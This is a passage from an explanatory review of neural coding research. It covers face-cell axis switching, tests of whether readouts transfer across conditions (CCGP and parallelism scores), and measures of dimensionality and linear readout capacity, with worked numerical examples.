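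Strong firing alone does not cause the switch. The 100 most effective non-face images drove the cells about 29% more strongly than the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered the switch. AM switched later than ML, so feedback from AM is unlikely to cause the switch in ML. The researchers suspect that local connections cause it, and in a simulated network, units that inhibited one another could produce a reversal. The researchers have not yet tested this by interfering with those connections in a monkey.

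The percentages apply to the 151 ML cells selected from 563 recorded units. The selection excluded any cell whose responses did not fit a linear model. The study therefore shows that cells with good axis tuning often switch axes, but not how common axis tuning is in the patch.

### Linear within a class and a time window

These results rule out one fixed axis per cell, but an axis still describes the responses well if the researcher fits it to one class of image in one period. The model then becomes

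r = **c**ₖₜ·**f** + c₀,ₖₜ

where k is the class (face or object) and t is the time window. In a simplified example with one feature, a cell responds to three objects and three faces:

| Image | Feature value | Response at 80–100 ms | Response at 120–140 ms | One line fitted to all the later responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Object 2 | −2 | 10 | 10 | 11.4 |
| Object 3 | −1 | 15 | 15 | 15.7 |
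| Face 1 | 1 | 25 | 35 | 24.3 |
| Face 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 28.6 |
| Face 3 | 3 | 35 | 25 | 32.9 |

In the early window, the rule 20 + 5f fits all six images perfectly. Later it still fits the objects, but the faces follow 40 − 5f. A single line fitted to all the later responses explains 73% of the variance because it captures the large difference between faces and objects. But it predicts the strongest response for face 3, which produces the weakest response of the three faces. The overall score does not show this error, so it is worth calculating the fit separately within each class.

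The example also shows why readouts fail across the switch. A readout based on the early rule maps a response of 25 to a feature value of 1, so when face 3 produces that response in the later window, the readout identifies it as face 1.

Chang and Tsao's results are consistent with this. They used only faces and averaged responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so each of their axes combines responses from before and after the switch, for a single class of image. Such an axis can predict the cell's responses to new faces well, but it is not a fixed property of the cell.

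### Recordings from people

Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in the temporal lobe, so researchers can look for the same codes in people. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A neural computational framework for face processing in the human temporal lobe*, found axis coding of faces in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, especially in the fusiform gyrus. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports axis coding of objects at 41% of recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right.

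These recordings cannot show whether single human neurons follow axes, because each channel picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The summed response of axis cells is linear in the features, but the summed response of exemplar cells could also rise steadily along an axis if more of their stored faces lay towards one end.

In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and amygdala, while patients viewed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons they analysed, 155 responded selectively to particular people. Of these, 53 responded to one person and the other 102 to two or three on average.

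For 42 of those 102 neurons, the people had similar faces, as measured by features from a network trained to recognise faces. Their faces fell within one region of the feature space, and the neuron responded to faces in that region whether or not the patient knew the person. This is closer to the exemplar model than to the axis model because the response falls off in every direction, but the region is broad enough to include several people.

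Cao, Zhang and colleagues used the axes from the ventral temporal cortex to build a feature space and found that neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to particular regions of it. A later stage could therefore turn a dense code for features, in which many cells respond to every face, into a sparse code for individuals. This step has to be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of axis cells only produces another axis. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* reports neurons that respond similarly to regions of a feature space for objects.

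## Testing whether a readout transfers to new conditions

To find out whether a readout transfers, researchers have to fit it in some conditions and test it in others. In the face patches, Shi and colleagues' readouts worked on new faces within the period of the response they were trained on but failed outside it. Testing on held-out trials from the same period would not have revealed that failure.

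### Why held-out trials are a weak test

Suppose a monkey does a task in two contexts, and in each context some trials end in a reward and others don't, which makes four conditions. In the simplest code that doesn't support transfer, each of four neurons responds to a different condition by firing 10 spikes per second above baseline. A readout of context fitted to all four conditions has weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), and its output is −10 in the first context and 10 in the second. A readout fitted only to rewarded trials has weights (−1, 0, 1, 0). It gives the same outputs on rewarded trials, but its output on unrewarded trials is 0 in both contexts.

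| Condition | Neurons 1 to 4 | Fitted to all conditions | Fitted to rewarded trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | 10, 0, 0, 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Context 1, no reward | 0, 10, 0, 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Context 2, reward | 0, 0, 10, 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Context 2, no reward | 0, 0, 0, 10 | +10 | 0 |

The first readout will keep identifying the context on new trials, as long as they come from the same four conditions. But the two conditions of context 1 have nothing in common in this code, and the readout has only learned which conditions go with which label. It could learn any other split of the conditions just as easily. The second readout gives zero for both unrewarded conditions, so it performs at chance on them.

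Random codes behave similarly. If each condition produces a random pattern across many neurons, the patterns are nearly at right angles to one another. Seven neurons are enough for a linear readout to split eight randomly placed conditions into any two groups, provided the noise is small. Most experiments record far more neurons than they have conditions, so a readout's success on held-out trials is weak evidence that the code reflects anything the conditions share.

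### Four conditions at the corners of a square

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed two measures of transfer. Both give high scores when the four conditions form a square, as they do for these two neurons:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Context readout: 0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂ | Reward readout: −0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
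| Context 1, no reward | 20 | 20 | 28 | 4 |
| Context 1, reward | 14 | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| Context 2, no reward | 28 | 26 | 38 | 4 |
| Context 2, reward | 22 | 34 | 38 | 14 |

Both neurons respond to both context and reward. A context readout fitted only to rewarded trials gives outputs of 28 and 38 for the two contexts, so its threshold is midway between them, at 33. The unrewarded conditions give the same two outputs, so the readout works on them unchanged. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, d′ is 2 and accuracy is 84% on both rewarded and unrewarded trials.

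Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training, averaged over different choices of training conditions. Holding out each level of reward in turn gives a CCGP of 84% for context, and holding out each context in turn gives the same figure for reward.

The score depends on the training conditions. A readout trained on context 1 with reward against context 2 without reward can't separate the effect of context from the effect of reward, and it gets only 50% on the other two conditions. Averaging over all four possible training pairs would lower the CCGP for context to 67%, even though the square is perfect. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues reduced this problem by training on three conditions from each side, testing on the remaining two, and averaging the results over all 16 possible splits.

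The parallelism score is the cosine similarity between one variable's coding directions in different conditions. In the square, going from context 1 to context 2 changes activity by (8, 6) with or without reward, so the score is 1. In the code with one neuron per condition, the two changes are (−10, 0, 10, 0) and (0, −10, 0, 10), which are at right angles, so the score is 0.

With eight conditions, it is less obvious which ones to compare. The researchers match each of the four conditions on one side with one on the other, which gives four coding directions **v**₁ to **v**₄, each scaled to length 1. They average the cosines of the six angles between them, then repeat this for all 24 possible matchings and keep the highest average:

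parallelism score = max over matchings of the mean of **v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ

Both measures can also fall below chance. Suppose the variable groups diagonally opposite corners of the square, so that "context 1 with reward" and "context 2 without reward" form the first group. A readout trained in context 1 learns that more activity along the reward direction means the first group. In context 2, more activity means the second group, so the readout gets only 16% right. The parallelism score is −1.

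### Parallel directions with poor transfer

A high parallelism score does not guarantee a high CCGP. Suppose reward changes activity by (2, 14) instead of (−6, 8), which turns the square into a parallelogram. The context directions are still parallel, but reward now raises the output of the context readout by 10:

| Condition | Output of the context readout |
|---|---|
| Context 1, no reward | 28 |
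| Context 2, no reward | 38 |
| Context 1, reward | 38 |
| Context 2, reward | 48 |

A readout trained on unrewarded trials has a threshold of 33, so it assigns most rewarded trials to context 2 and classifies 58% of them correctly. A readout fitted to all four conditions could reach at least 76% accuracy by using different weights.

Nearly all the errors here go one way, and d′ along the trained weights is still 2 on the rewarded trials. Calculating d′ as well as accuracy on the test conditions therefore helps show whether the direction failed to transfer or only the threshold. Bernardi and colleagues mention two other causes of a mismatch. The test conditions may be closer together than the training conditions, and the shape of the noise can tilt the fitted weights away from the coding direction.

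### A task with a hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to four abstract images. Each monkey held down a button while an image was shown, then released the button or kept holding it after the image disappeared. The correct action earned a drink for two of the images, but only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial for the other two.

After 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and two of the images also switched between rewarded and unrewarded. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for every combination of context, reward and action.

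In the trials the researchers analysed, nothing on the screen identified the context. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. But once they had seen that the rules had changed for one or more images, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they must have inferred that the other rules had changed too.

A balanced dichotomy splits the conditions into two equal groups, and eight conditions can be split this way in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. Testing all 35 shows whether the three task variables have a special status in the code or are just three of the many splits a decoder can extract.

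### Decodable and abstract variables

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The last two are frontal areas where earlier studies had found neurons that encode rules.

Bernardi and colleagues first analysed the 900 milliseconds ending 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, before these areas could respond to it. Any information about reward and action therefore came from the previous trial. Ordinary decoders could extract most of the 35 dichotomies in every area, but few had a CCGP above chance. They describe a variable with a CCGP above chance as being in an abstract format. The last column below covers the next 900 milliseconds, when reward and action refer to the current trial.

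| Area | Abstract before the response to the image | Abstract after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Context, reward | Context, reward, action |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Context, reward, action | Reward, action |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Context, reward, action | Reward, action; context very weakly |

Action in the hippocampus before the image appeared was decodable but not abstract. Context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared is a clearer example, with ordinary decoding accuracy of about 0.9 but cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) at chance, which is 0.5. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, ordinary decoding accuracy for context was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. An analyst with only the ordinary decoding scores would have concluded that the two areas represented context in the same way.

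Transfer may be lost because the monkey has to combine the context and the image nonlinearly to choose an action. A weighted sum of the two is not enough, because the correct action for every image reverses between contexts. Nonlinear mixing would make the effect of context differ from image to image. The researchers suggest this explanation but could not test it, because the decision happened too quickly for them to measure CCGP during it.

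### What counts as chance

Shuffling the condition labels, as in a permutation test, removes all information about the conditions, so it is a suitable baseline for ordinary decoding. For CCGP, the more important comparison is with a code that contains plenty of information but has no useful structure, like the random patterns described above.

Bernardi and colleagues built a geometric random model to find the range of CCGP values that random arrangements of the conditions produce. They moved the average activity for each of the eight conditions to a random position, then rescaled the positions so that the conditions differed as much overall as in the recordings. They kept the trial-to-trial noise from the data but shuffled it across neurons, separately for each condition. Over many repetitions, CCGP averages 0.5, but individual arrangements can be well above or below that by chance, and collecting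 more trials would not remove this scatter.

The researchers counted a CCGP as above chance if it was more than two standard deviations above the random average. With 35 dichotomies, about one would pass by luck. This matters less for context, reward and action, because the researchers had specified those three in advance. The other 32 scores cannot serve as a baseline, because many of those dichotomies overlap with the three. For example, swapping one condition from each side of the context split produces a dichotomy that still agrees with context on six of the eight conditions.

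In a further check on a small artificial network trained to report two properties of handwritten digits, both measures picked out exactly those two properties.

### A distorted box

If context, reward and action each changed activity in one fixed direction, at right angles to the others, the eight conditions would form the corners of a box. Researchers call this three-variable version of the square a perfectly factorized representation. It supports transfer for all three variables, but a linear readout cannot make many of the other splits, such as separating one pair of diagonally opposite corners of the square from the other pair.

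Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all balanced dichotomies, so it should be fairly low for a box. Before the image appeared, it was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Afterwards it was 0.88 or 0.89 in all three.

To see whether a box could produce these values, the researchers simulated boxes with side lengths adjusted to match the measured CCGP for the three variables. They ran 100 simulations for each area and time window. The measured shattering dimensionality was higher than in every simulation, by more than ten times the standard deviation across simulations. The simulated noise was simpler than real neural noise, but the gap in shattering dimensionality is large. The real arrangement seems to be a box distorted enough to allow other splits but not enough to prevent transfer.

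### Transfer on error trials

The researchers also trained the context readouts only on trials where the monkeys chose correctly, then tested them on other correct trials and on error trials. They left out the first five trials after each context switch, so most of the errors probably did not come from the monkeys failing to notice the switch. The table gives the drop in readout accuracy from correct trials to error trials, with one standard deviation of uncertainty.

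| Area | Drop in CCGP | Drop in ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The drop in CCGP was statistically significant in all three areas, but the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant in any. However, the two drops were almost the same size in the two frontal areas, and ordinary decoding missed significance there because its uncertainty was about three times as large. The data link transfer to performance, but they do not show that errors affected transfer more than ordinary decoding, so they do not establish that errors occur when the geometry breaks down while the information survives.

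### Learning to infer in human patients

The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study were already experts when recording began, so the study could not show when the geometry appeared. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons while people with implanted electrodes learned a task that required a similar kind of inference. They recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 patients, according to *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' own account of the study.

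The areas included the hippocampus, the amygdala, the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex. Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in an abstract format at the same time. Patients could observe some of these variables but had to discover a hidden one. The abstract format appeared only after patients had learned to make the inference.

Some patients learned by trial and error and others from spoken instructions, but the resulting hippocampal geometry was similar. The geometry is therefore less likely to be a by-product of many rewards and mistakes. The before-and-after comparison is also stronger evidence of a link with behaviour than the monkeys' error trials, although people's confidence, attention or other things can also change as they master a task.

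The monkeys had abstract codes in both frontal areas, while the patients' medial frontal cortex did not represent several variables this way. The two findings may not conflict, because the monkeys had much more practice and the electrodes were not in exactly the same places. Negative results are also weaker evidence than positive ones, because noisy recordings or small samples lower CCGP even if the underlying geometry is good.

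### Position codes for different agents

The variables so far had two values each and came from tasks with separate trials. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer during continuous movement. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase one or two fleeing prey around a screen. The "chosen" prey was the one the patient eventually caught.

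The researchers trained a linear readout to decode whether one agent was on the left or right of the screen, then tested it on another agent. For patients with enough eye-tracking data, they did the same with the point the player was looking at.

| Trained on the position of | Tested on the position of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Player's avatar | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Player's avatar | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
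| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Player's avatar | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

The scores of 0.32 and 0.26 are significantly below chance, as with the diagonal of the square. Chericoni and colleagues interpret them as transfer with a reversed axis, comparing the two codes to photographic negatives. A neuron with fixed weights would swap left and right, so by the usual standard the readout failed to transfer. But the codes are still related, because reversing the answers would give accuracies of 0.68 and 0.74.

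The game itself could produce much of this pattern. The avatar follows the chosen prey, so the two are often on the same side of the screen, while the unchosen prey may often be on the other side. Suppose the neurons tracked only the avatar, and the chosen prey was on the same side 73% of the time. A perfect readout of the avatar's side would then be right about the prey's side 73% of the time, even though no neuron responded to the prey. The researchers estimated chance by shuffling the left and right labels, which does not rule out this explanation.

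Other results suggest that the neurons tracked more than the avatar. In a model that accounted for the other positions, 26% of neurons tracked the chosen prey. The ten main directions of variation in the avatar's maps captured 71% of the variance in those maps but only 12% in the maps for the chosen prey. So the hippocampus probably has separate codes for the avatar and the prey, but how well a readout transfers between them remains uncertain. Balancing the data so that the avatar and prey are on the same side half the time would test this more cleanly.

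### Limits of the transfer tests

The held-out conditions in these tests are new to the decoder but not to the animal. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times. The researchers assume that transfer between familiar conditions predicts transfer to new ones. They suggest testing this by pairing a new cue with three of the four conditions in each context, then checking whether the monkey responds correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth.

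With only eight conditions, an average CCGP of 0.7 could mean moderate transfer everywhere, or nearly perfect transfer to some conditions and complete failure on others, so it helps to report the result for each split.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded most of their neurons in different sessions, then combined the data across sessions and both monkeys into artificial trials. This removes the noise that neurons share on a real trial. If that noise lies along the coding direction for context, a readout in the brain would do worse than the reported scores. The link with behaviour is also only a correlation. The monkeys could have made the same inferences without an abstract code for context, for example by memorising which sequences of trials occur.

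Learning can also make hippocampal codes less similar. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, followed thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice as they learned two virtual corridors. The corridors looked identical except for one cue, which indicated whether water would be available at a near or a far location. Early in training, matching places in the two corridors usually produced similar activity. With practice, the patterns became nearly orthogonal in most places, but they stayed similar at the beginnings and ends of the corridors.

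Sun and colleagues measured the similarity of activity patterns, which is different from CCGP. But if every place in every corridor had its own orthogonal pattern, the code would resemble the one with a separate neuron for each condition, and a readout fitted in one corridor would perform at chance in the other. Separate patterns are useful to these mice because they have to lick at different places in corridors that look the same.

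Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, found a related difference between the two areas. Mice chose between two ports, one more likely to give a reward, and the better port switched from time to time. The researchers then repeated the task with the same rules but different port layouts. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex tended to respond to the same events in every layout, such as starting a trial or receiving a reward. Hippocampal responses depended more on the layout, and some changed completely.

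Whether the hippocampus has an abstract code depends on which conditions the experimenter varies. Bernardi and colleagues found an abstract code for context in monkeys that saw the same four images throughout, so their result does not show that a readout would still work with four new images.

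## Measuring dimensionality and what it means for a linear readout

Bernardi and colleagues' distorted box supported transfer and also allowed splits that a perfect box rules out. The number of splits a readout can make depends on the code's dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions the activity uses. A recording of 300 neurons has 300 axes, but if the neurons mostly rise and fall together, the activity stays close to a line or a plane in that space.

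### The participation ratio

The participation ratio combines the variances of the activity along its principal components, written λ, into a single number:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If activity varies equally along k directions and not at all along the others, D equals k. Otherwise D is lower than the number of directions with any variance. In this example, the variances always add up to 15:

| Variances | Participation ratio |
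|---|---|
| 15, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 9, 3, 3 | 2.27 |
| 7, 7, 1 | 2.27 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 3 |

The two middle rows come from *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025). One describes an elongated cloud of points and the other a flat one, so the participation ratio does not determine the shape of the activity.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of directions. A tiny amount of variance along a new direction barely changes it, whereas a strict count would go up by one. This makes it useful for summarising noisy data, but it can be a poor guide to what a linear readout can do, because the readout can put a large weight on a direction with little variance.

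### Seven splits out of 35

Suppose context, reward and action each take the value +1 or −1, and the eight conditions sit at the corners of a cube. The participation ratio is 3. There are 35 balanced dichotomies, or ways to divide the conditions into two groups of four, and a linear readout can separate the groups in only seven of them.

Three of the seven are the variables themselves. The other four are majority rules, one of which tests whether at least two of the variables are +1. A readout can apply this rule by adding the three coordinates, which gives 3, 1, −1 or −3, and setting the threshold at zero. Each of the other three majority rules comes from reversing the sign of a different variable.

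Exclusive-or is one of the 28 splits that fail. It groups the conditions by whether two variables, such as context and reward, have the same value. For any weights, the outputs for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as the outputs for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The first two outputs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. The monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study needed a rule like this to combine the image with the context.

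Without noise, a readout with the best weights for each split still gets seven of the eight conditions right on 24 of the 28 splits and six right on the other four, so the average accuracy over all 35 splits is 89%. A high shattering dimensionality is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a simulated box with similar noise.

### Adding a third dimension to a square

A code can gain exclusive-or without giving up transfer. Take four conditions, with context c and a second variable v each equal to +1 or −1, and place them at

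(c, v, d·c·v)

When d is zero, this is a flat square. When d is above zero, the third coordinate is positive if c and v match and negative if they differ, so reading out that coordinate alone gives exclusive-or.

The extra coordinate also tilts the coding directions for context. Going from c = −1 to c = +1 changes activity by (2, 0, 2d) when v is +1, and by (2, 0, −2d) when v is −1. The cosine of the angle between these changes is the parallelism score:

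(1 − d²) / (1 + d²)

At d = 0.5 it is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A context readout fitted where v is +1 has weights in the direction (1, 0, d). Where v is −1, this readout outputs c(1 − d²), which has the correct sign until d reaches 1. The table adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate.

| d | Participation ratio | Parallelism of context | Context accuracy on the held-out value of v | Exclusive-or accuracy |
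|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 97% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.6 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 2.83 | 0.28 | 76% | 93% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 98% |

At d = 1, all four conditions are equally far apart and context no longer transfers. At intermediate values of d, the code supports both kinds of readout, and both work well at d = 0.5. Transfer can therefore be good with a parallelism score of 0.6.

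The balance depends on the noise. At d = 0.1 the participation ratio is 2.02, almost the same as for the flat square. But a readout gets exclusive-or right 98% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

No weighted sum of c and v equals c·v, so the third coordinate requires neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied how such neurons affect dimensionality in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three. The monkeys then had to recognise the sequence in some blocks and look at the two objects in the right order in others. This gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

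The researchers first altered each neuron's responses to have the same average in both tasks. They could still decode the task from the population. With equal averages, no single weighted sum can separate the tasks perfectly, so the information had to come from how neurons responded to combinations of task and objects.

The researchers then estimated dimensionality from the number of labelings a linear readout could produce, rather than from variances. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to label 24 conditions with 0 or 1. They estimated how many of these a linear readout could produce and took the base-2 logarithm. As they added neurons, the result approached 24, the highest possible value. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable gave a result below 8.

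The curve is extrapolated beyond the 237 recorded neurons, using extra neurons that the researchers made by swapping the object labels on recorded ones. The logarithm works as a measure of dimension only when there are many conditions. For the cube, which has only eight corners, a linear readout can produce 104 of the 256 possible labellings, so the logarithm would give a dimension of 6.7 instead of 3.

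The dimensionality was much lower on error trials than on correct trials, where it was close to its maximum of 12. This comparison used 121 neurons and the 12 conditions of the task in which the monkeys looked at the objects in order. The researchers could decode both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys apparently still remembered the objects when they chose wrongly.

Removing the linear part of each neuron's selectivity left a clear difference between correct and error trials, but removing the nonlinear part eliminated it. Differences in the number of trials, firing rates or variability did not explain the drop. Still, the link between the change in activity and the errors is a correlation, and something like a lapse in attention could have caused both.

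*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar effect in mice that had to combine two cues to choose which way to turn. The rewarded direction was the exclusive-or of the cues. Each cell in the retrosplenial cortex carried on average 86% less information about this exclusive-or on error trials.

### A power law in mouse visual cortex

An experiment with 24 conditions can't find more than 24 dimensions. Stringer and colleagues avoided such a low limit in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) by showing awake mice about 2,800 natural images, each twice, while recording about 10,000 neurons in V1. Noise differs between two presentations of an image, so the shared variation reflects the image. The researchers used this shared variation to estimate the variance along each component without the noise.

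The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n. The images also have a power law, but the result remained after the researchers removed that power law from the images. With 10,000 components, a 1/n spectrum has a participation ratio of about 58, but the components after the first 58 still hold a large share of the variance.

Stringer and colleagues interpreted the 1/n spectrum as a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. A code carries the most information when variance is spread evenly over many components. But if the variance falls too slowly from one component to the next, two nearly identical images can produce very different responses.

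To see why, suppose the stimulus is a single number, such as an angle, and the nth component of the response follows a wave with n cycles. A small change in the stimulus changes this component at a rate proportional to n, so it contributes to the squared change in the whole response in proportion to n² times its variance. If the variance falls as 1/n^α, the total is proportional to the sum of n^(2−α), which is finite only if α is above 3. A stimulus that varies in D dimensions has many more waves at each level of detail, and α only has to be above 1 + 2/D. Natural images vary in many dimensions, so their threshold is just above 1, close to the measured value of α.

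Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed the same recordings and disputed the slope. They argued that noise had distorted the original estimates, partly by changing which directions the analysis selected as components. Their method estimates the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on, then finds the spectrum that best fits them. In simulations with known slopes, it recovered the correct slopes, while the original method gave slopes that were too shallow.

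In the real data, they found that the variance fell as about 1/n^0.5 over the first ten components and 1/n^1.2 after that. The steeper slope still satisfies the smoothness limit for natural images, but the spectrum is no longer right at the limit, which weakens the argument that V1 is as efficient as smoothness allows.

This makes V1 higher-dimensional than a 1/n law predicts by one measure and lower-dimensional by another. The participation ratio was 1.68 times higher than predicted, because the first ten components have more equal variances. But 357 components captured 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional.

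The participation ratio and the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance can rank two sets of variances in opposite orders. Variances of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of 3.3, and it takes four components to reach 75% of the total. Variances of 3, 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 have a higher participation ratio, 3.6, but three components are enough.

### How the sample affects the estimate

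The participation ratio tends to come out too low when there are few neurons or few stimuli. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for P stimuli and Q neurons:

1/D(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D(true)

If the true dimensionality is 50, an experiment with 200 stimuli and 100 neurons will give an estimate of about 29. A researcher who used the same stimuli and recorded 100 neurons in one area and 400 in another would get about 29 and 36, even if the true dimensionality were 50 in both.

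Their correction leaves out the terms that cause the bias, in which a stimulus or a neuron is paired with itself. If each stimulus appears at least twice, they can also correct for noise. They tested the method on recordings from mouse V1, macaque V4 and IT, and human IT. The corrected value stayed nearly constant when they used smaller subsets of the neurons or images, while the uncorrected value changed considerably.

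Correlations between neurons determine what happens as recordings get larger. If N neurons have equal variance and a typical correlation of r between pairs (the root mean square), the participation ratio is

D = N / (1 + (N − 1)r²)

With r = 0.1, the participation ratio is 9.2 for 10 neurons, 50 for 100 and 91 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 100. Wang and colleagues derived a more general form of this limit. In whole-brain recordings from larval zebrafish, with about 2,000 small groups of neurons per fish, the participation ratio levelled off as they predicted.

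*Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and faster between stimuli than during them. This need not conflict with the zebrafish result, because growth is also nearly linear at the start of the curve. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolated from recordings in mice to larger populations and found that dimensionality grew more slowly than the number of neurons.

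These studies of zebrafish and rats included spontaneous activity, while Stringer's spectrum covers only responses to images. Their dimensionalities are therefore not directly comparable.

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed fMRI responses to thousands of natural scenes and found a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of components. They conclude that the dimensionality of human visual cortex is ill-defined and that published estimates probably reflect the size of each dataset.

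The researchers fitted an exponent of about 1.6, but they warn that it depends on the method and can't be compared directly with the mouse result. If the exponent is accurate, the participation ratio is only about 4.5, however many components the spectrum contains. It therefore leaves out most of the components in which they detected a signal.

### Cover's theorem

Another approach is to ask how many patterns a readout can sort into two groups. Suppose P patterns lie at random positions in the activity space of N neurons, and each gets a random label, A or B. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out the chance that some set of weights labels every pattern correctly. For a boundary through the origin, this chance equals that of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

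With 100 neurons and 200 patterns, the chance is exactly 50%. With 150 patterns it is over 99.9%, and with 250 it is below 0.1%. The switch from almost certain success to almost certain failure happens at about 2N patterns, and it becomes sharper as N grows. Capacity is the number of patterns per neuron at which this switch happens, so it is 2 for random points.

An experiment with 300 neurons and 24 conditions is far below this limit, so a linear readout can almost certainly reproduce any labels the researcher assigns to the conditions, even arbitrary ones. But this capacity does not limit how many concepts a population can hold, because a network can store many more features than it has units if only a few features are active at once.

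### Capacity for object manifolds

A readout that recognises objects must give every view of an object the same label, so it has to classify whole manifolds instead of points. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, calculated the capacity for simple shapes with random centres, directions and labels. In 2018 they extended the theory to manifolds of general shape.

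The simplest manifold is a line segment, which could represent one object at different contrasts. Its radius R is half its length, relative to the distance between centres. The capacity α then follows

1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R

At R = 1, the two ends of a segment are as unrelated as two random points, so separating P segments is as hard as separating 2P points. If the segments are infinitely long, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all of them, or a line would cross the boundary. This uses one dimension per line and leaves N − P dimensions for separating the centres. The limit is then P = 2(N − P), which gives P = 2N/3, or two-thirds of an object per neuron.

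For balls of radius 1 with D dimensions, the capacity is 2/(D + 1).

| Manifold of each object | Capacity per neuron | Objects that 300 neurons can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 600 |
| Segment of radius 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Endless line | 2/3 | 200 |
| Five-dimensional ball of radius 1 | 1/3 | 100 |
| 29-dimensional ball of radius 1 | 1/15 | 20 |

Higher dimensionality lowers capacity in the manifold theory, whereas in the prefrontal cortex it allowed more readouts. Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimensionality of the average responses to different conditions, and spreading these averages over more dimensions lets a linear readout separate them in more ways. In the manifold theory, D is the dimensionality of the variation among responses to one object, which a readout has to ignore. A single participation ratio for all the responses to all the objects mixes these two kinds of dimensionality.

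A high-dimensional manifold can still be easy to separate if it is small. When the dimension D is large and the radius R is small, capacity depends on R√D, so halving the radius offsets a fourfold increase in dimension. A 100-dimensional ball with a radius of 0.1 has a capacity of about 0.5, compared with 0.02 at a radius of 1.

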